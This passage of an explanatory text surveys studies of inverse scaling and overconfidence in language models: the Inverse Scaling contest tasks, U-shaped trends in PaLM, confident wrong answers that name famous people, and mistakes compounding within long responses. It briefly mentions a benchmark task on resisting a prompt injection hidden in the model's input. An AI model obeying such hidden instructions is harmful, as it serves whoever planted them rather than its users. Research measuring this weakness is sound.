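In 2022 and 2023, researchers looked for other tasks on which larger models do worse, a pattern known as inverse scaling. In *Inverse Scaling*, McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues (2023) describe a public contest that drew 99 submissions and awarded prizes to 11. Most of the model families they tested were base models, including GPT-3, OPT, Gopher and Chinchilla. They use "larger" to mean trained with more compute, whether from more parameters or more data.

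| Suggested cause | Winning tasks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Memorized text overrides the prompt | 4 | The model has to repeat a sentence containing a typo but corrects it. |
| The model imitates flawed patterns in text | 1 | Given "if P then Q" and "Q is false", the model has to conclude that P is false. |
| An easier task resembles the real one | 4 | The model has to round to significant figures, but another option rounds to decimal places. |
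| Correct examples are misleading | 2 | In the examples, every good bet wins and every bad one loses. The model then has to judge a good bet that lost. |

People found these tasks easy, agreeing with the intended answers at least 98% of the time on every task.

For ten of the tasks, the contest scored models by their log loss on the correct option, after rescaling the options' probabilities to sum to 1. Suppose that on a two-option question, a model gives the correct option a probability of 40% and a larger model gives it 10%. Both choose the wrong option, but the loss rises from 0.92 to 2.30 nats. The contest could therefore detect growing confidence in wrong answers even when accuracy stayed the same.

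Accuracy alone can also reveal overconfidence if it falls below chance. The top answer to a two-option question always has a probability of at least 50%, so a model that is right 30% of the time must have an ECE of at least 0.20. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes below-chance accuracy on *Hindsight Neglect*, the task about bets. Models start near chance and fall below it at around 10²² operations of training compute, which is between the amounts used for Kadavath's two smallest models. The task is also a clear case of in-context examples causing overconfidence, since each example is correct but together they suggest the wrong rule.

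The trend often reverses in even larger models. In *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, Wei, Kim and colleagues (2022) tested Google's PaLM models with 1, 8, 62 and 540 billion parameters. The largest had about five times as much training compute as any model in the contest results. As model size increased, performance fell and then recovered on six of the eleven tasks, got worse on four, and improved throughout on one.

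Wei and colleagues speculate that small models guess because they can do neither the real task nor an easier one that resembles it. Medium-sized models would do the easier task and confidently choose its answer, while the largest models could ignore the easier task. If so, overconfidence should peak at medium sizes, but Wei and colleagues measured performance, not calibration.

On several of the tasks where performance recovered, the largest model was still no better than the smallest. On one, where the model has to break a repeating pattern, even the best PaLM model scored far below chance, so every size must have been overconfident. Adding a single solved example to the prompt helped the largest model on all four tasks where performance had kept getting worse with size. With the example, performance on three of them fell and then recovered as size increased, and on the fourth it stayed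 level.

Performance can also improve with scale and then get worse, as McKenzie and colleagues found on *Prompt Injection*, where the model has to ignore an instruction hidden in its input. Neither an improving nor a worsening trend can safely be extrapolated to larger models.

*Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) gave the contest tasks to reasoning models, which are trained to write out long reasoning before they answer. Longer reasoning made performance only minimally worse, but the test varied the length of the reasoning, not the size of the model. *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026) reports inverse scaling on 7.7% of the benchmark problems it examined. Some downward trends on individual problems will occur by chance, and the figure doesn't show whether larger models were more confident in their mistakes.

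### Familiar names

A model may also be confident in a wrong answer because the answer names someone well known, an effect described earlier for multiple-choice options. Ni, Bi and colleagues (2025), in *Popular but Wrong*, studied this effect in written answers by asking for the directors of films, the performers of songs and the birthplaces of basketball players. They estimated how well known each answer was from the number of Wikipedia language editions that cover it, and how closely it was linked to the subject of the question from the number of Wikipedia articles that mention both.

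About 40% to 70% of ChatGPT's wrong answers were better known than the right ones; for example, a model might name a more famous director. On films and songs, wrong answers more closely linked to the question generally received more confidence. This relationship did not weaken with size across Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters. Among wrong answers, the rank correlation between confidence and shared Wikipedia mentions went from 0.20 to 0.23 on films and from 0.22 to 0.24 on songs. These correlations show which wrong answers received more confidence, but not whether confidence in wrong answers rose overall.

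All six models in the study had post-training, so the study is not evidence about base models. Its results are also correlational, and the researchers had no access to the models' training data.

The level of confidence depends heavily on how it is measured. The researchers averaged the probabilities of an answer's tokens, which makes long answers look more certain than they are. If a name has three tokens with probabilities of 0.5, 0.95 and 0.95, the average is 0.80, but the probability of the whole name is only 0.45. Average confidence in wrong answers was 0.765 by this measure, but only 0.317 when the researchers measured how much sampled answers agreed.

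They then trained a small network to correct the models' confidence. With confidence as its only input, the network cut the average ECE from 0.356 to 0.052 but left the AUROC almost unchanged. Adding the count of shared Wikipedia mentions lowered the ECE only slightly further, to 0.050, but raised the AUROC from 0.840 to 0.877. The count, which reflects how closely an answer is linked to the question, therefore helped mainly to separate right answers from wrong ones rather than to correct the general level of confidence.

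### Mistakes that multiply within a response

In a long response, one mistake can lead to another because the model continues from what it has already written. Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, claims that this happens faster in larger models. All the models in the preprint are post-trained. They are Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, run with reasoning mode off, and instruction-tuned OLMo 3 and Llama 3 models with 1 to 32 billion.

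The models wrote biographies and other factual texts, and the AI model Claude checked each claim, in most tests by searching the web. Chakrabarti then estimated the rate of unsupported claims at the start and end of a response. The main measure, called degradation, is

(rate at the end − rate at the start) / rate at the start.

On biographies, it grew about 39-fold, from 5.8% in the Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion parameters to 229.6% in the one with 32 billion.

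Dividing by the starting rate exaggerates the difference between sizes. A model that begins with 90% of its claims unsupported can't have a degradation above 11%, because the rate can't exceed 100%. A model that begins at 14% could reach over 600%. A simpler straight-line fit to the same biographies makes it possible to compare the rates directly:

| Qwen3 model | Unsupported at the start | Unsupported at the end | Rise in points | Relative rise |
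|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 90.4% | 93.1% | 2.7 | 3% |
| 1.7 billion | 82.5% | 89.6% | 7.1 | 9% |
| 4 billion | 56.6% | 80.9% | 24.3 | 43% |
| 8 billion | 40.6% | 58.3% | 17.7 | 44% |
| 14 billion | 21.7% | 36.9% | 15.2 | 70% |
| 32 billion | 20.3% | 42.6% | 22.3 | 110% |

The relative rise grows with each increase in model size, but the rise in percentage points shows no steady trend from 4 billion parameters upward. Even at the end of a response, the largest model makes less than half as many unsupported claims as the smallest. The title's claim that reliability scales inversely is therefore true of the relative rise but not of the error rate.

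Odds are a fairer basis for comparison because they aren't capped at 100%. On a larger set of factual prompts, the odds of an unsupported claim grew over the course of a response by a factor of 1.5 in the smallest Qwen3 model, 2.7 in the 4-billion-parameter model and 3.1 in the largest. Larger models get worse somewhat faster by this measure, but the growth factor only doubles from the smallest model to the largest.

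Chakrabarti also compared what followed a supported claim with what followed an unsupported one. This comparison used only responses that contained both kinds of claim, to reduce the effect of topics a model knew nothing about.

| Qwen3 model | Next claim unsupported, after a supported one | After an unsupported one | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 74% | 80% | 1.08 |
| 1.7 billion | 48% | 68% | 1.40 |
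| 4 billion | 39% | 60% | 1.54 |
| 8 billion | 29% | 50% | 1.71 |

The ratio rises with model size, but the difference in percentage points barely changes above 1.7 billion parameters. Some of this difference may not be caused by earlier mistakes. For example, a biography might give several dates in a row, and if the model is bad at dates, its mistakes will cluster there even if none causes the next.

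One intervention gives some evidence that earlier choices do matter. After a model made its first unsupported claim, Chakrabarti used a larger model from the same family to adjust the probabilities of the next tokens. This reduced the spread of the disagreement between the two models without changing its average. Later unsupported claims fell by 35% to 74%, but these figures come from the best setting for each model, and the larger model's own knowledge may have contributed to the drop.

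The difference between small and large models persisted when tokens were sampled at lower temperatures, though that check used only 32 prompts. The main pattern of uncertainty after a mistake also held when the larger comparison model came from a different family. No person checked Claude's labels, so errors in them could affect all the results.

The preprint also measures uncertainty by sampling alternatives and computing the entropy of their meanings. For unsupported claims that came right after another unsupported claim, this entropy fell from 0.264 in the smallest Qwen3 model to 0.167 in the 8-billion-parameter model. Larger models were less uncertain about their mistakes, but this could also happen if models stayed calibrated as they became more accurate.

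The results partly resemble those of Cao and colleagues on entropy calibration, who found that larger base models accumulate error on prose almost as fast as smaller ones. Here too, the rise in unsupported claims, measured in percentage points, shows no steady improvement above 4 billion parameters. But Cao and colleagues' base models became too uncertain as they wrote, while the post-trained models quickly became certain again after a mistake. In the four smaller Qwen3 models, token-level uncertainty spiked at the first unsupported claim, then halved within one token. Post-training may explain this difference, since it generally lowers entropy, but neither study ran both measurements on the same models.
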